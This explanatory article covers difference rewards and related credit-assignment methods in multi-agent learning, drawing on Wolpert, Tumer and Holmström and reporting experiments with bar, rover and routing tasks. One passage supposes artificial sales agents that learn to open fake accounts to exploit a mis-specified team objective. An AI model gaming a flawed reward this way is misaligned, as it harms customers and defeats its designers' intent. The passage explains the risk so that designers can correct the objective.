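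### Measuring both properties

Under the strict definition, a reward is either factored or not, but a designer may want to know how often a reward that isn't factored violates the definition. In a footnote, Wolpert suggested several ways to measure this, including the probability that a random change in the agent's action moves its reward and $G$ in the same direction.

Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, turned this kind of measure into a practical tool. Their degree of factoredness is

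$$F_i = \frac{\sum_a \sum_{a'} u\big[(g_i(a) - g_i(a'))\,(G(a) - G(a'))\big]}{\sum_a \sum_{a'} 1}$$

where $a'$ differs from $a$ only in agent $i$'s action, and $u[x]$ is 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula counts the comparisons in which the reward and $G$ agree and divides by the total number of comparisons. Learnability is the ratio from the definition of opacity turned upside down:

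$$L_i(a, a') = \frac{|g_i(a) - g_i(a_i', a_{-i})|}{|g_i(a) - g_i(a_i, a_{-i}')|}$$

The designer averages this ratio over many pairs of joint actions. In the router example, each joint action can be paired with only one other in which both agents choose differently, so the average has four terms. When both agents use X, agent 1 can change the team reward by 1 point and agent 2 can change it by 8, a ratio of 1/8. The ratios for the other three joint actions are 3/8, 1/12 and 1/4, and the average of all four is 0.21. For the difference reward, the ratios are 1/2, 3/2, 1/2 and 3/2, which average 1. Agent 2 has no effect on agent 1's local reward, so that reward's learnability is infinite, or "perfect".

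The last column of the table below shows how many times agent 1 must try each link to learn which has the higher average reward while agent 2 chooses at random. It uses the two-standard-error rule from earlier.

| Agent 1's reward | Degree of factoredness | Learnability | Trials of each link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 100% | 0.21 | 208 |
| Local | 50% | Infinite | 1 |
| Difference | 100% | 1 | 8 |

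The difference reward is as well aligned as the team reward, but agent 1 needs only 1/26 as many trials to learn from it. The team reward is much easier for agent 2 to learn from than for agent 1, because agent 2's choice changes $G$ by 8 or 12 points while agent 1's changes it by only 1 or 3. The learnability of the team reward for agent 2 is therefore about 6.7.

The degree of factoredness can mislead because it gives every comparison the same weight, although some situations arise more often than others. Agent 2 does better on X whatever agent 1 does, so it will probably learn to stay there. From then on, the local reward is wrong every time agent 1 compares its two links, and the team earns 13 points instead of 14. The learnability score can also mislead because it is an average of ratios. If the other agents cannot affect the reward at even one joint action, the ratio there is infinite,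 which makes the average infinite too.

The measures are still useful for ruling out poor rewards before training any agents. They depend only on the task and the rewards, not on the learning algorithm. In a simulated task with moving rovers, Agogino and Tumer found that selecting good rewards with these measures was about 100 times faster than running full simulations.

### Why the two requirements conflict

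The conflict arises when an agent's best action depends on what the others do. In the router example, a factored reward for agent 1 must rank Y above X when agent 2 uses X, and X above Y when agent 2 uses Y. A reward that doesn't depend on agent 2's action gives the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Tumer and Wolpert note that a system generally cannot both be factored and have perfect learnability for every agent.

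The example also shows how much noise a designer has to accept. Write $g_{XY}$ for agent 1's reward when agent 1 uses X and agent 2 uses Y, and so on. For any factored reward, agent 1's influence is the sum of two positive gaps, and rearranging the terms gives

$$(g_{YX} - g_{XX}) + (g_{XY} - g_{YY}) = (g_{XY} - g_{XX}) + (g_{YX} - g_{YY})$$

Both gaps on the right come from changing agent 2's action, so their sum cannot be larger than agent 2's total influence on the reward. Agent 2's total influence on any factored reward, over the whole table, must therefore be at least as large as agent 1's. With the difference reward, each agent's total influence is 4 points, the best possible balance. With the team reward, agent 1's is still 4 points but agent 2's is 20.

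The conflict disappears if each agent's options rank in the same order whatever the others do, as in the earlier example with separate contributions. In most shared tasks, the ranking depends on what the others do. For example, a road is a good choice until it fills up, and searching a place is worth little if another agent has already searched it.

Wolpert and Tumer compare the two requirements to the way a company pays its staff. Stock options give employees a reason to raise the company's value, so these options are roughly factored. But employees of a large company can hardly see how their own work affects the share price. Wolpert and Tumer suggest this is why options work better in small companies.

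### Had economists already considered noise?

Wolpert and Tumer claimed that conventional work in mechanism design had not considered the signal-to-noise problem. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how rules, such as those of an auction, can lead self-interested people to the outcome a designer wants. Like the anti-trust regulator mentioned earlier, the designer can only add incentives to what people already want. Tumer and Wolpert also point out that most of the theory concerns equilibrium, where everyone has already found their best action. A designer who could choose the agents' rewards freely and count on them to reach a good equilibrium could simply give every agent the team reward. Choosing rewards is harder than that because real agents have to learn which actions are best.

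Wolpert later broadened the claim, writing that signal-to-noise issues were "essentially never considered in economics". This is wrong, because economists who study employment contracts had been working on noisy measures of performance since the 1970s.

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered an employer who sees an outcome $x$, such as profit, but not the worker's effort $e$. Luck also affects $x$. Suppose the employer can observe some further signal $y$ at no cost. Holmström proved that a contract using $y$ can make both sides better off if and only if $y$ carries information about effort that $x$ does not. The signal is useless when the joint probability of $x$ and $y$ has the form

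$$f(x, y; e) = g(x, y)\, h(x; e)$$

because the probability of $y$ then no longer depends on effort once $x$ is known. Otherwise even a very noisy signal has some value. This result became known as the informativeness principle. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes it as widely believed to be the most robust result in its field, with a substantial influence on work about pay, insurance and regulation.

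One of Holmström's examples is close to multi-agent credit assignment. A repairman maintains some parts of a machine, but another part that can fail is outside his control. If the employer knows only how long the machine ran, the repairman's pay depends partly on how long that other part lasts. If the employer can find out which part failed, a better contract pays him more for the same running time when the failure was outside his control.

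The performance of other workers can also be a useful signal. Suppose two salespeople work in the same market, and each one's sales are the sum of their own effort and a shared effect $\varepsilon$ from the state of the economy:

$$x_1 = e_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad x_2 = e_2 + \varepsilon$$

Paying the first salesperson according to $x_1 - x_2 = e_1 - e_2$ removes the effect of the economy. This is called relative performance evaluation, and it resembles a difference reward because the employer subtracts something the first salesperson cannot change. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), also by Holmström, concludes that comparing workers is valuable only for the information it provides, not for the competition itself.

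But the scheme is aligned with the first salesperson's own sales, not with the firm's total. If the first salesperson can help or hinder the second, they can influence $x_2$ and earn more by hindering their colleague. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warns that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation. A difference reward based on the firm's total sales would count the colleague's lost sales against the person who caused them.

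Economists had another reason for removing noise. In Holmström's 1979 model, workers dislike risk, so the employer has to compensate them if their pay varies with luck. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an employer gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral worker, who cares only about average pay. As Holmström explains in his lecture, the employer can let such a worker keep the whole outcome in exchange for a fixed fee.

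Standard reinforcement learning agents are risk-neutral in this sense because they maximize expected reward, so noise in the team reward would not harm them in a model of this kind. But the model assumes that the worker already knows how effort affects the outcome. Agent 1 in the router example doesn't know which link is better and needs 208 trials of each to find out from the team reward. The search for a less noisy performance measure was not new. Wolpert and Tumer's contribution was to treat noise as an obstacle to learning, which this branch of economics had not done.

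### When G itself is wrong

A factored reward is aligned with $G$ as the designer wrote it, which may not be what the designer wants. The framework takes $G$ as given, and Wolpert writes, "We are always provided a G". Tumer and Wolpert acknowledge that a designer sometimes has to construct it, for example from the welfare of the individual agents. Using the agents' total welfare would lead to different behaviour than using the welfare of the worst-off agent. A reward can score perfectly on factoredness and learnability for either version of $G$, so these measures can't help the designer choose between them.

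In his Nobel lecture, Holmström uses the American bank Wells Fargo as an example of strong incentives with the wrong target. Some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. Suppose a designer of artificial sales agents makes the same mistake and defines $G$ as the number of accounts opened. Each agent's difference reward is then the number of accounts that would not exist without it, including fake ones. If an agent discovers how to open fake accounts, its reward rises immediately. With a team reward, noise from hundreds of other agents might have hidden that increase for some time. A difference reward makes it easier for agents to learn what raises $G$, so it also makes it easier for them to exploit a mistake in $G$.

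Holmström often advises firms to use weaker financial incentives, and sometimes not to tie pay to performance at all. Firms can do this because their employees have other reasons to work well. An artificial agent that learns only from its reward has no such reasons, and it learns nothing from a constant reward. The designer therefore has to correct $G$ itself, for example by subtracting points for accounts that customers never asked for, and then recalculate every agent's reward from the corrected $G$.

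## How does a difference reward isolate one agent's contribution?

A designer who has settled on $G$ still has to turn it into a separate reward for each agent. A simple way to do this and keep every reward factored is to subtract something from $G$ that the agent cannot change:

$$U_i(a) = G(a) - \Gamma(a_{-i})$$

$\Gamma$ can be any function of the other agents' actions. Wolpert and Tumer call every reward of this form a difference utility. The team reward is the difference utility with $\Gamma$ equal to zero.

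Every difference utility is factored. If agent $i$ switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ while the others stay as they are, its reward changes by

$$\big[G(a_i', a_{-i}) - \Gamma(a_{-i})\big] - \big[G(a_i, a_{-i}) - \Gamma(a_{-i})\big] = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

The two $\Gamma$ terms cancel, so the reward rises or falls by exactly as much as $G$ does.

Factoredness doesn't require such an exact match, but the match matters when an agent cannot see what the others did and has to compare average rewards. In the earlier example with two routers, suppose agent 2 uses each link half the time. The network then scores 9 points on average when agent 1 uses X and 8 when it uses Y. Agent 1's difference reward averages 2 on X and 1 on Y, which preserves both the order and the one-point gap. Suppose the designer then multiplies that reward by 10 whenever agent 2 uses X. The new reward is still factored,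 but it averages 6.5 on X and 10 on Y, so agent 1 learns to prefer the wrong link. Wolpert's *Product Distribution Field Theory* states that difference utilities are the only rewards guaranteed to preserve the gaps between an agent's average results, whatever probabilities the agents use to choose their actions.

Multiplying a difference utility by the same positive number in every situation doesn't change its ranking, but it can change how an agent explores. Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes experiments in which an agent picks each action with a probability that depends on the gaps between its reward estimates. A larger multiplier widens these gaps, so the agent tries actions with lower estimates less often.

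### Which noise cancels

The proof works for any $\Gamma$, so the designer can choose the one that removes the most noise. The usual choice is to calculate $G$ a second time with agent $i$'s action replaced by a fixed default action, $a_i^0$:

$$\text{WLU}_i(a) = G(a) - G(a_i^0, a_{-i})$$

This is the difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer call it the wonderful life utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born.

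When $G$ is a sum of separate contributions, $v_1(a_1) + \dots + v_n(a_n)$, every other agent's contribution appears in both terms and cancels:

$$\text{WLU}_i(a) = v_i(a_i) - v_i(a_i^0)$$

The reward then contains no noise from the other agents. In the first two-agent example, with the bad action as the default, agent 1 receives 2 for its good action and 0 for its bad one, whatever agent 2 does. The designer only needs to know how to calculate $G$ for a joint action that didn't happen, not the agents' separate contributions.

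Some noise remains when contributions interact. Wolpert and Tumer study this with variations of the bar problem, a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur about people deciding when to go to a bar. An evening is boring if too few people come and unpleasant if too many do. Suppose there are ten agents and three nights, each agent attends one night, and a night with attendance $x$ is worth

$$\phi(x) = x\,e^{-x/3}$$

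A night chosen by $x$ agents adds $\phi(x)$ to $G$, the total for the three nights, and $\phi(x)$ is highest at $x = 3$. The other nine agents have already chosen, with 2 on night 1, 3 on night 2 and 4 on night 3. The difference reward in the table uses the agent's absence as the default. Without agent 1, $G$ would be $\phi(2) + \phi(3) + \phi(4) = 3.185$.

| Agent 1 chooses | Attendance | G | Difference reward |
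|---|---|---|---|
| Night 1 | 3, 3, 4 | 3.262 | +0.077 |
| Night 2 | 2, 4, 4 | 3.136 | −0.049 |
| Night 3 | 2, 3, 5 | 3.075 | −0.110 |

Both rewards rank the nights in the same order, with the same gaps between them. The difference reward also shows whether the agent's presence helps. On nights 2 and 3, the team would do better if agent 1 stayed home.

Suppose agent 1 is on night 1, and one of the others moves from night 2 to night 3. $G$ falls from 3.262 to 3.075, but agent 1's difference reward stays at +0.077. The nights that agent 1 doesn't attend have the same value with and without it, so they cancel, and its reward is $\phi(3) - \phi(2)$. To calculate this, the agent needs to know only the attendance on its own night. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari note in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* that this kind of cancellation often makes the difference reward easier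 to calculate than $G$ itself.

Suppose instead that one of the others moves from night 1 to night 3. $G$ falls to 3.075 again, but this time agent 1's difference reward rises to +0.310, because one more person on night 1 is worth more when fewer people are there. The reward still depends on other agents, but only on those who affect the value of agent 1's choice.

Wolpert and Tumer derived a general formula for the improvement in their 1999 survey. It applies when actions can vary continuously, and it compares the learnability $\lambda$ of the two rewards for small changes:

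$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{WLU}}}{\lambda_G} = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{-i}\, G(a) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{-i}\, G(a) - \nabla_{-i}\, G(a_i^0, a_{-i}) \rVert}$$

$\nabla_{-i}$ is how fast $G$ changes as the other agents vary their actions. Agent $i$'s own influence doesn't appear because it is identical for both rewards, as *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains. The ratio is large if the others' actions affect $G$ in nearly the same way whether agent $i$ takes its real action or the default. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of a typical resident of Peoria, Illinois, whose behaviour makes almost no difference to how a resident of Los Angeles affects the American economy. Subtracting the default case therefore removes almost all of the Los Angeles resident's influence from the Peoria resident's reward.

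The ratio can also be less than 1. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and $G$ is +1 if they keep to the same side and −1 if they don't. The default action is "left". When robot 1 goes left, its difference reward is always 0. When it goes right, its reward is 1 − (−1) = 2 if the other robot also goes right, and −1 − 1 = −2 if the other goes left. The reward for going right therefore varies by 4 points, while the team reward varies by 2. If robot 1 tries both sides equally often, it needs twice as many trials to compare them with the difference reward as with the team reward. The difference reward is still factored, but this default adds noise.

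### Choosing the default action

Wolpert and Tumer call replacing an agent's action with a default "clamping", and they call the default the "clamping parameter". Their 2001 paper illustrates two kinds of default with four players who each have three possible moves. Each player's move is a row of three numbers, with a 1 for the chosen move and 0 for the others. The table below shows player 2 being clamped, using moves chosen for illustration.

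| | Actual moves | Player 2 clamped to null | Player 2 clamped to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **Player 2** | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| **Player 3** | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **Player 4** | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **Total** | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 2⅓, 1⅓, ⅓ |

The null default often amounts to removing the player, and the reward is then closely related to an older idea in economics, making people bear the costs they impose on others. The average default spreads the player evenly over all three moves. No real player could do this, but the default still works if the formula for $G$ accepts fractions, as $\phi$ does for an attendance of 2⅓. It isn't available if the designer can get $G$ only by running a simulator that requires whole actions.

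The third possibility is an ordinary action, such as "night 2" or "left", which is useful when an agent can't sensibly be absent. For example, a self-driving car always has some steering angle, and an angle of zero means driving straight ahead, which may be the worst thing it could do.

Setting an agent's action to all zeros doesn't always mean removing the agent, either. In one task that Wolpert and colleagues studied, each agent picks three of four music formats by naming the one it won't use, so clamping its move to zeros means it uses all four. Clamping to an action in which the agent uses no format did worse. Wolpert and colleagues present this result as a shortcoming of methods borrowed from economics. It also fits the advice to clamp near the agent's average action, because an agent that uses three of four formats uses each one three quarters of the time on average, which is closer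 to using all of them than to using none.

In lecture slides on this work, Vidal reduces the practical advice to two rules. The first is to subtract the global reward the team would have received if the agent had taken some fixed action. The second is to try to make that fixed action the agent's average one. This second rule comes from another difference utility, which Wolpert and Tumer derived by finding the subtraction that would remove the most noise.

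### The aristocrat utility

The aristocrat utility subtracts the result the team could expect if agent $i$ chose again at random from its own policy, with everyone else's actions unchanged:

$$\text{AU}_i(a) = G(a) - E[G \mid a_{-i}] = G(a) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b)\, G(b, a_{-i})$$

The sum is over all of agent $i$'s possible actions $b$, and $\pi_i(b)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $b$. The reward measures how much better an action is than the agent's average action, and Wolpert and Tumer named it loosely after this comparison.

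If agent 1 in the bar problem picks each night with probability one third, the expected result is (3.262 + 3.136 + 3.075)/3 = 3.157. Its aristocrat utility is then +0.104 for night 1, −0.022 for night 2 and −0.083 for night 3. The gaps between the nights are the same as before, but the three rewards now average zero.

Wolpert and Tumer claim that this choice of $\Gamma$ minimizes expected opacity among all difference utilities, under what they call "usually benign approximations". The reason is easier to see in the version of learnability that Tumer and Wolpert use, which is a signal-to-noise ratio for comparing two actions, $b$ and $b'$:

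$$\Lambda_f = \frac{\big|\,E[U \mid b] - E[U \mid b']\,\big|}{\sqrt{\sum_{c} f(c)\,\text{Var}(U \mid c)}}$$

The numerator is the gap between the average rewards for the two actions. The denominator is the noise, averaged over the agent's actions $c$ with weights $f$ that add up to 1. When the agents choose independently, every difference utility has the same numerator, so the best one has the least noise.

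When one of the other nine agents moves from night 1 to night 3, $G$ falls by 0.187 if agent 1 is on night 1, by 0.420 if it is on night 2 and by 0.443 if it is on night 3. The differences between these numbers are useful to agent 1, because night 1 has become a better choice relative to the others. No difference utility can remove these differences. The part common to all three numbers is useless to agent 1, and subtracting $\Gamma$ can remove it. Subtracting a single number from all three leaves the smallest sum of squares when that number is their average, 0.350. The aristocrat utility's subtracted term falls by exactly this amount.

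The table shows how much each reward shifts after this move. The average default is an agent spread evenly over the three nights.

| Agent 1 is on | Team reward | Difference reward, null default | Difference reward, average default | Aristocrat utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night 1 | −0.187 | +0.233 | +0.151 | +0.163 |
| Night 2 | −0.420 | 0 | −0.082 | −0.070 |
| Night 3 | −0.443 | −0.022 | −0.105 | −0.093 |
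| Typical size (root mean square) | 0.369 | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

Before the move, agent 1's own choice could change the team reward by at most 0.187, so one other agent can shift that reward by more than twice as much as agent 1 can. Suppose the other agent keeps switching between nights 1 and 3 at random while everyone else keeps the same night. To compare its nights with the same average accuracy, agent 1 would need about ten times as many trials with the team reward as with the aristocrat utility, and about seven times as many as with the null default.

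The same reasoning explains why no default could have helped the robots in the corridor. With equal weights, the average of $G$ over robot 1's two sides is always zero, so the aristocrat utility equals the team reward. If the robot tries both sides equally often, no other difference utility is less noisy.

### Which actions should count most?

The weights in the average determine what the aristocrat utility does best. Using the agent's own action probabilities as weights minimizes the noise in the rewards the agent typically receives. But to compare its actions, the agent also needs accurate estimates for the ones it rarely takes, and it has the fewest trials of those.

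Wolpert worked out the best weights for this purpose. He considered agents that keep their policies fixed for a block of rounds, estimate the average result of each action, and then update. If the agent has tried action $b$ a total of $\tau_b$ times in the block, the least noisy choice is

$$\Gamma(a_{-i}) = \sum_b w_b\, G(b, a_{-i}), \qquad w_b = \frac{1/\tau_b}{\sum_c 1/\tau_c}$$

The agent's rarest actions therefore get the most weight, which is almost the opposite of weighting by its policy. If agent 1 has spent 80 rounds on night 1 and 10 on each of the other two, its policy weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while Wolpert's are about 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. If one other agent switches at random between nights 1 and 3, Wolpert's weights leave less than a tenth of the total squared error in agent 1's three estimates.

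The two sets of weights agree when the agent has tried every action equally often. If the agent has hardly ever tried one particular action, almost all the weight falls on that action, and the formula becomes a difference reward with it as the default. The two rewards that Wolpert and Tumer had proposed separately are thus special cases of the same formula. The aristocrat utility is optimal for a particular choice of weights, and a designer should choose the weights according to how the agents learn. Wolpert also cautions that no known result guarantees that lower variance makes the updates more accurate when all the agents update at once.

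### The self-consistency problem

The aristocrat utility is hard to use because it depends on the agent's policy. As Wolpert and Tumer point out, an agent that starts to receive this reward will change the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. The reward is then no longer the aristocrat utility for the agent's actual policy.

Suppose agent 1 starts by choosing night 3 in 90% of rounds and each of the other nights in 5%. The expected result is 3.087. A visit to night 2 gives a result of 3.136, so it earns about +0.048. Agent 1 later discovers that night 1 is better and chooses it in 90% of rounds. If the designer updates the expected result, it rises to 3.246, and a visit to night 1 now earns only +0.016. If agent 1 hasn't tried night 2 since the beginning, its old estimate of +0.048 makes night 2 look better than night 1. Another visit would correct the mistake, because night 2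 now earns −0.110. The other nine agents haven't moved, so the error comes entirely from changes in agent 1's own policy.

In this example, the reward is factored at every moment because, for any fixed policy, the subtracted term doesn't depend on the action agent 1 takes in that round. The problem arises only when an agent compares rewards it received under different policies.

One solution is to fix the weights in advance. Wolpert and colleagues used equal weights for all actions throughout their experiments. The subtracted term then depends only on the other agents, and the reward for a given joint action never changes. Equal weights may no longer be the best choice if the agent comes to favour some actions, but the reward remains factored.

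The calculation can still take a lot of computation, because the designer needs the value of $G$ for every action the agent might have taken. *Look Back* (2026) counts the reward evaluations each method needs in a one-step problem with $K$ agents. A difference reward with one default per agent needs $1 + K$ evaluations per round. A baseline that averages over an agent's alternative actions, as the aristocrat utility does, needs $1 + 20K$. With 60 agents, that is 61 evaluations compared with 1,201.

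### Approximating the average

Clamping an agent to its average action avoids most of this computation. The aristocrat utility subtracts the average of $G$ over the agent's actions, which takes many evaluations of $G$, while the average default subtracts $G$ at the average action, which takes only one. Physicists call this kind of substitution a mean-field approximation. If the designer fixes the average action in advance, the substitution also avoids the self-consistency problem.

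The average default and the aristocrat utility are identical if $G$ changes linearly as the agent shifts from one action to another. They differ in the bar problem because $\phi$ is curved. With agent 1 spread over the three nights, $G$ is $\phi(2⅓) + \phi(3⅓) + \phi(4⅓) = 3.191$, while the average of the three real results is 3.157. The null default's 3.185 is closer to that average, but a constant difference in level doesn't affect which night agent 1 prefers. To remove noise, the subtracted term has to change by the right amount when other agents move. When one of them moves from night 1 to night 3, the aristocrat utility's term falls by 0.350, the average default's by 0.338 and the null default's by 0.420. The average default therefore removes nearly as much noise as the aristocrat utility, as the last two columns of the table show.

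The approximation is less reliable when $G$ has sharp jumps. If a bridge collapses when a tenth lorry drives onto it, the effect of a third of a lorry may be a poor estimate of the average effect of a whole one. Wolpert and Tumer expect good results only for relatively smooth $G$.

A designer who can't use fractional actions can draw a real one at random. Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, trains groups of simulated cars that steer by any angle up to 45 degrees either way. Each car has infinitely many possible actions, so a designer can't list and average them all. Huang argues that choosing a default by hand requires detailed knowledge of each task, and instead draws it from the record of the car's past actions. As the car settles into a way of driving, the default comes to resemble its usual behaviour.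 Averaging over many such draws would approximate an aristocrat utility for the car's past policy. In Huang's tests, however, a single draw worked better than an average of several, although averaging should reduce noise. This may be because a neural network estimates $G$ in this method, so its errors matter as well as the noise from other agents.

Learning stays unbiased whether the default is drawn from experience or fixed by hand, so the reasons to draw it from experience are convenience and lower noise.

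### Actions with later effects

So far each agent has acted once, at the same time as the others. In a task with several steps, an agent's action can change what others do later, and replacing only that action may no longer give a factored reward.

Suppose agent 1 can open a gate, and agent 2 then carries a crate through it if the gate is open. $G$ is 5 if the crate arrives and 0 otherwise. If agent 1 opens the gate, the crate is delivered and $G = 5$. Changing only "gate open" to "gate shut" in the record leaves the crate delivered, so $G$ is still 5 and agent 1's reward is 5 − 5 = 0. Agent 1 also gets 0 if it leaves the gate shut. Both actions earn the same reward, even though opening the gate adds 5 to $G$, because the subtracted term still includes a delivery that depended on agent 1 opening the gate.

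Wolpert and Tumer solve this by clamping everything the agent's action could have affected, which they call the agent's effect set. In the example, the effect set includes the gate and the delivery. With both clamped, $G$ is 0, and agent 1 receives 5 for opening the gate. They prove that the reward is factored whenever the clamped set contains the whole effect set.

The clamped history doesn't need to be possible. A designer needs only the record of what happened and the formula for $G$, not a prediction of how events would have unfolded without the agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which works with teams of language models, instead constructs a second run of the task with one agent removed and subtracts that run's score from the original score.

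Clamping more than necessary keeps the reward aligned but makes it noisier. If the designer clamps every agent's actions, the subtracted term is a constant, and the reward is as noisy as the team reward. The effect set is the smallest set that Wolpert and Tumer's theorem guarantees to be safe, but in a large system the designer may not know exactly what is in it. For their network routing experiments, Wolpert and Tumer guessed each router's effect set in advance. They also suggest revising these guesses while the system runs, by watching which parts change with the agent's actions.

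## How well have difference rewards worked in experiments?

Most experiments on difference rewards keep the task and the learning algorithm fixed and change only the reward, so any gap in $G$ between two teams comes from the reward. The NASA group and its collaborators ran most of the early tests, from the late 1990s to about 2008.

### The bar problem

Wolpert and Tumer (2001) compared four rewards on the bar problem described earlier, averaging the results over 100 runs. Sixty agents, all simple learners, each chose among seven attendance patterns. In the simplest version, each pattern was a single night of the week, and a night with attendance $x$ was again worth $x\,e^{-x/3}$.

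Each of the seven nights is best with three people, so 60 people are far too many. The best arrangement puts three people on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, which is then too crowded to be any good.

| How 60 agents divide over seven nights | G |
|---|---|
| Three on each of six nights, 42 on the seventh | 6.62 |
| Every agent picks a night at random (average) | 3.75 |
| As evenly as possible | about 3.45 |

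Agents rewarded only for their own enjoyment end up with the even spread, the worst of the three. Each person's enjoyment of a night with $x$ visitors is $e^{-x/3}$, which falls with every extra visitor, so each agent moves to the emptiest night it can find until all the nights are equally full. The best arrangement cannot last among these agents, because someone on the night with 42 people enjoys almost nothing and would gain 0.26 by joining a night with three. The three people already there would lose 0.31 between them, but the newcomer's reward doesn't include their loss.

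A difference reward includes an agent's effect on others, and it also gives agents a reason to leave the even spread. Suppose two nights have nine people each and one agent moves from the first to the second. Its own enjoyment falls, but $G$ rises by about 0.016, because total enjoyment rises more on the first night than it falls on the second. The agent's difference reward rises by the same amount. As one night fills up, each extra person there does less harm, and agents keep leaving any other night that has more than three people.

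The team reward $G$ also rises by 0.016, but an agent would have difficulty detecting this increase. When all 60 agents choose at random, $G$ typically varies by about 0.16 from one week to the next, ten times the increase.

Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert summarize the group's earlier findings in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*. Agents with difference rewards reached the best $G$ much faster than agents with the team reward, sometimes by orders of magnitude. A default close to the agent's average action almost always led to a higher $G$ than the null default.

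The 2001 paper also varied the number of agents, up to 300, and the number of nights in each pattern. The number of nights affects which default is closest to an agent's average action. The closest default is "absent" for an agent that goes out one night in seven and "present every night" for one that goes out six nights in seven.

### Rovers on a grid

In the bar problem, each agent receives the reward for its choice immediately. Tumer and colleagues tested whether difference rewards also help agents that have to plan a sequence of moves. They put simulated rovers on a grid scattered with tokens worth between 0 and 1. A rover collects a token by entering its square, which removes the token until the next episode. $G$ is the total value the team collects.

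The experiment compared four rewards. The first was selfish and gave a rover the value of its own tokens. The second was $G$, and the third was the difference reward with the rover removed. The fourth was an approximate aristocrat utility, which averaged over only the four possible directions of the rover's latest move. An exact calculation would have averaged over every sequence of moves the rover might have made, and four directions over ten steps give more than a million sequences.

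With ten rovers on a 10×10 grid, the selfish rovers did worse than rovers moving at random because they all raced for the same valuable tokens. Rovers with the team reward learned slowly. Both groups got worse early in training, and only the team-reward group recovered. Rovers with either kind of difference utility performed almost optimally. The ranking was similar with 100 rovers on a 32×32 grid, except that the team reward was even harder to learn from. With only a few rovers, the selfish and team rewards were both acceptable, so most of the advantage of difference utilities appeared as the team grew.

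Tumer and colleagues explain the result with a small example. Two rovers have two moves each, and there are two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Rover 2 can reach either token, but rover 1 can reach only the one worth 10, and it needs both moves to get there.

| Rover 2 takes | Rover 1 takes | G | Rover 2's selfish reward | Rover 2's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 | Nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
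| The 5 | The 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Rover 2 contributes nothing by taking the larger token, because rover 1 would have collected it one step later. With the difference reward, rover 2 goes to the smaller token, and the team earns 15.

The approximate aristocrat utility did no better than the simpler difference reward, although in theory the aristocrat utility should do better. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the test used only a rough approximation, but it suggests that the theoretical advantage is easy to lose in a task with many steps.

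### Rovers with limited sight

Agogino and Tumer (2008) moved the rovers from a grid to an open plane, with 30 rovers and episodes of 15 steps. Variants of this rover domain became a standard test for difference rewards. *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration* (Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer, 2014) describes one in which the plane contains points of interest with different values. Each rover divides its surroundings into four quadrants and senses two numbers for each, one for rovers and one for points of interest, which reflect how many there are and how near they are. A small neural network turns these eight numbers into a movement. The rovers improve their networks by making random changes and keeping the ones that work, though early on they also keep some that don't.

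Only the best observation of each point counts. Suppose the nearest rover's observation of a point is worth 10 and the next nearest rover's would be worth 6. A local reward gives the two rovers 10 and 6, so both have a reason to stay. The difference reward gives the nearest rover 4, because the team would still have the observation worth 6 without it, and gives the second rover 0. In one of the layouts that Yliniemi and colleagues studied, a single valuable point lies on one side of the plane and many minor points lie on the other. A local reward draws the whole team to the valuable point, although the best plan is for one rover to study it while the rest cover the minor points.

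The 2008 study compared the team, local and difference rewards with a fourth designed for rovers that cannot see the whole plane. Under the difference reward, such a rover may not know about a teammate closer to the rock. It will then calculate that its own view is worth 6 to the team when it is worth nothing, so its reward is no longer reliably factored.

The hundredfold saving mentioned earlier came from this domain. It applies only to choosing a reward. The designer still has to train the team afterward, and the team doesn't learn a hundred times faster.

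### Packet routing and Braess' paradox

The NASA group's first practical target was data networks. Its work on routing drew on Braess' paradox, in which adding a road to a network makes everyone's journey longer.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from A to D. One route goes through B and the other through C. The roads AB and CD are narrow, and each takes $x/100$ minutes when $x$ drivers use it. The roads BD and AC are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, and everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Now someone builds an instant link from B to C. Each driver can save time by taking the two narrow roads and the link, whatever the others do. When all 4,000 do so, the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody wants to switch back, because either original route would now take 85 minutes.

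A difference reward based on total travel time reverses that last decision. The driver who switches travels 5 minutes longer but takes one car off road AB, which saves each of the other 3,999 drivers a hundredth of a minute. Total travel time falls by about 35 minutes, and the driver's difference reward rises by the same amount. The link is of some use if few drivers take it. In the best arrangement, 500 drivers do, and the average journey lasts 64.7 minutes.

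Tumer and Wolpert (2000), in *Collective Intelligence and Braess' Paradox*, simulated the same effect with data packets. When every router sent its traffic down the quickest path, adding capacity could reduce how much traffic the network carried. Routers that learned from rewards designed by the group's method avoided the paradox and substantially outperformed the quickest-path routers, even though they had less information and could only estimate the routing costs. In the journal version, *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2002) are slightly more cautious and say that the learning routers "almost always" avoided it.

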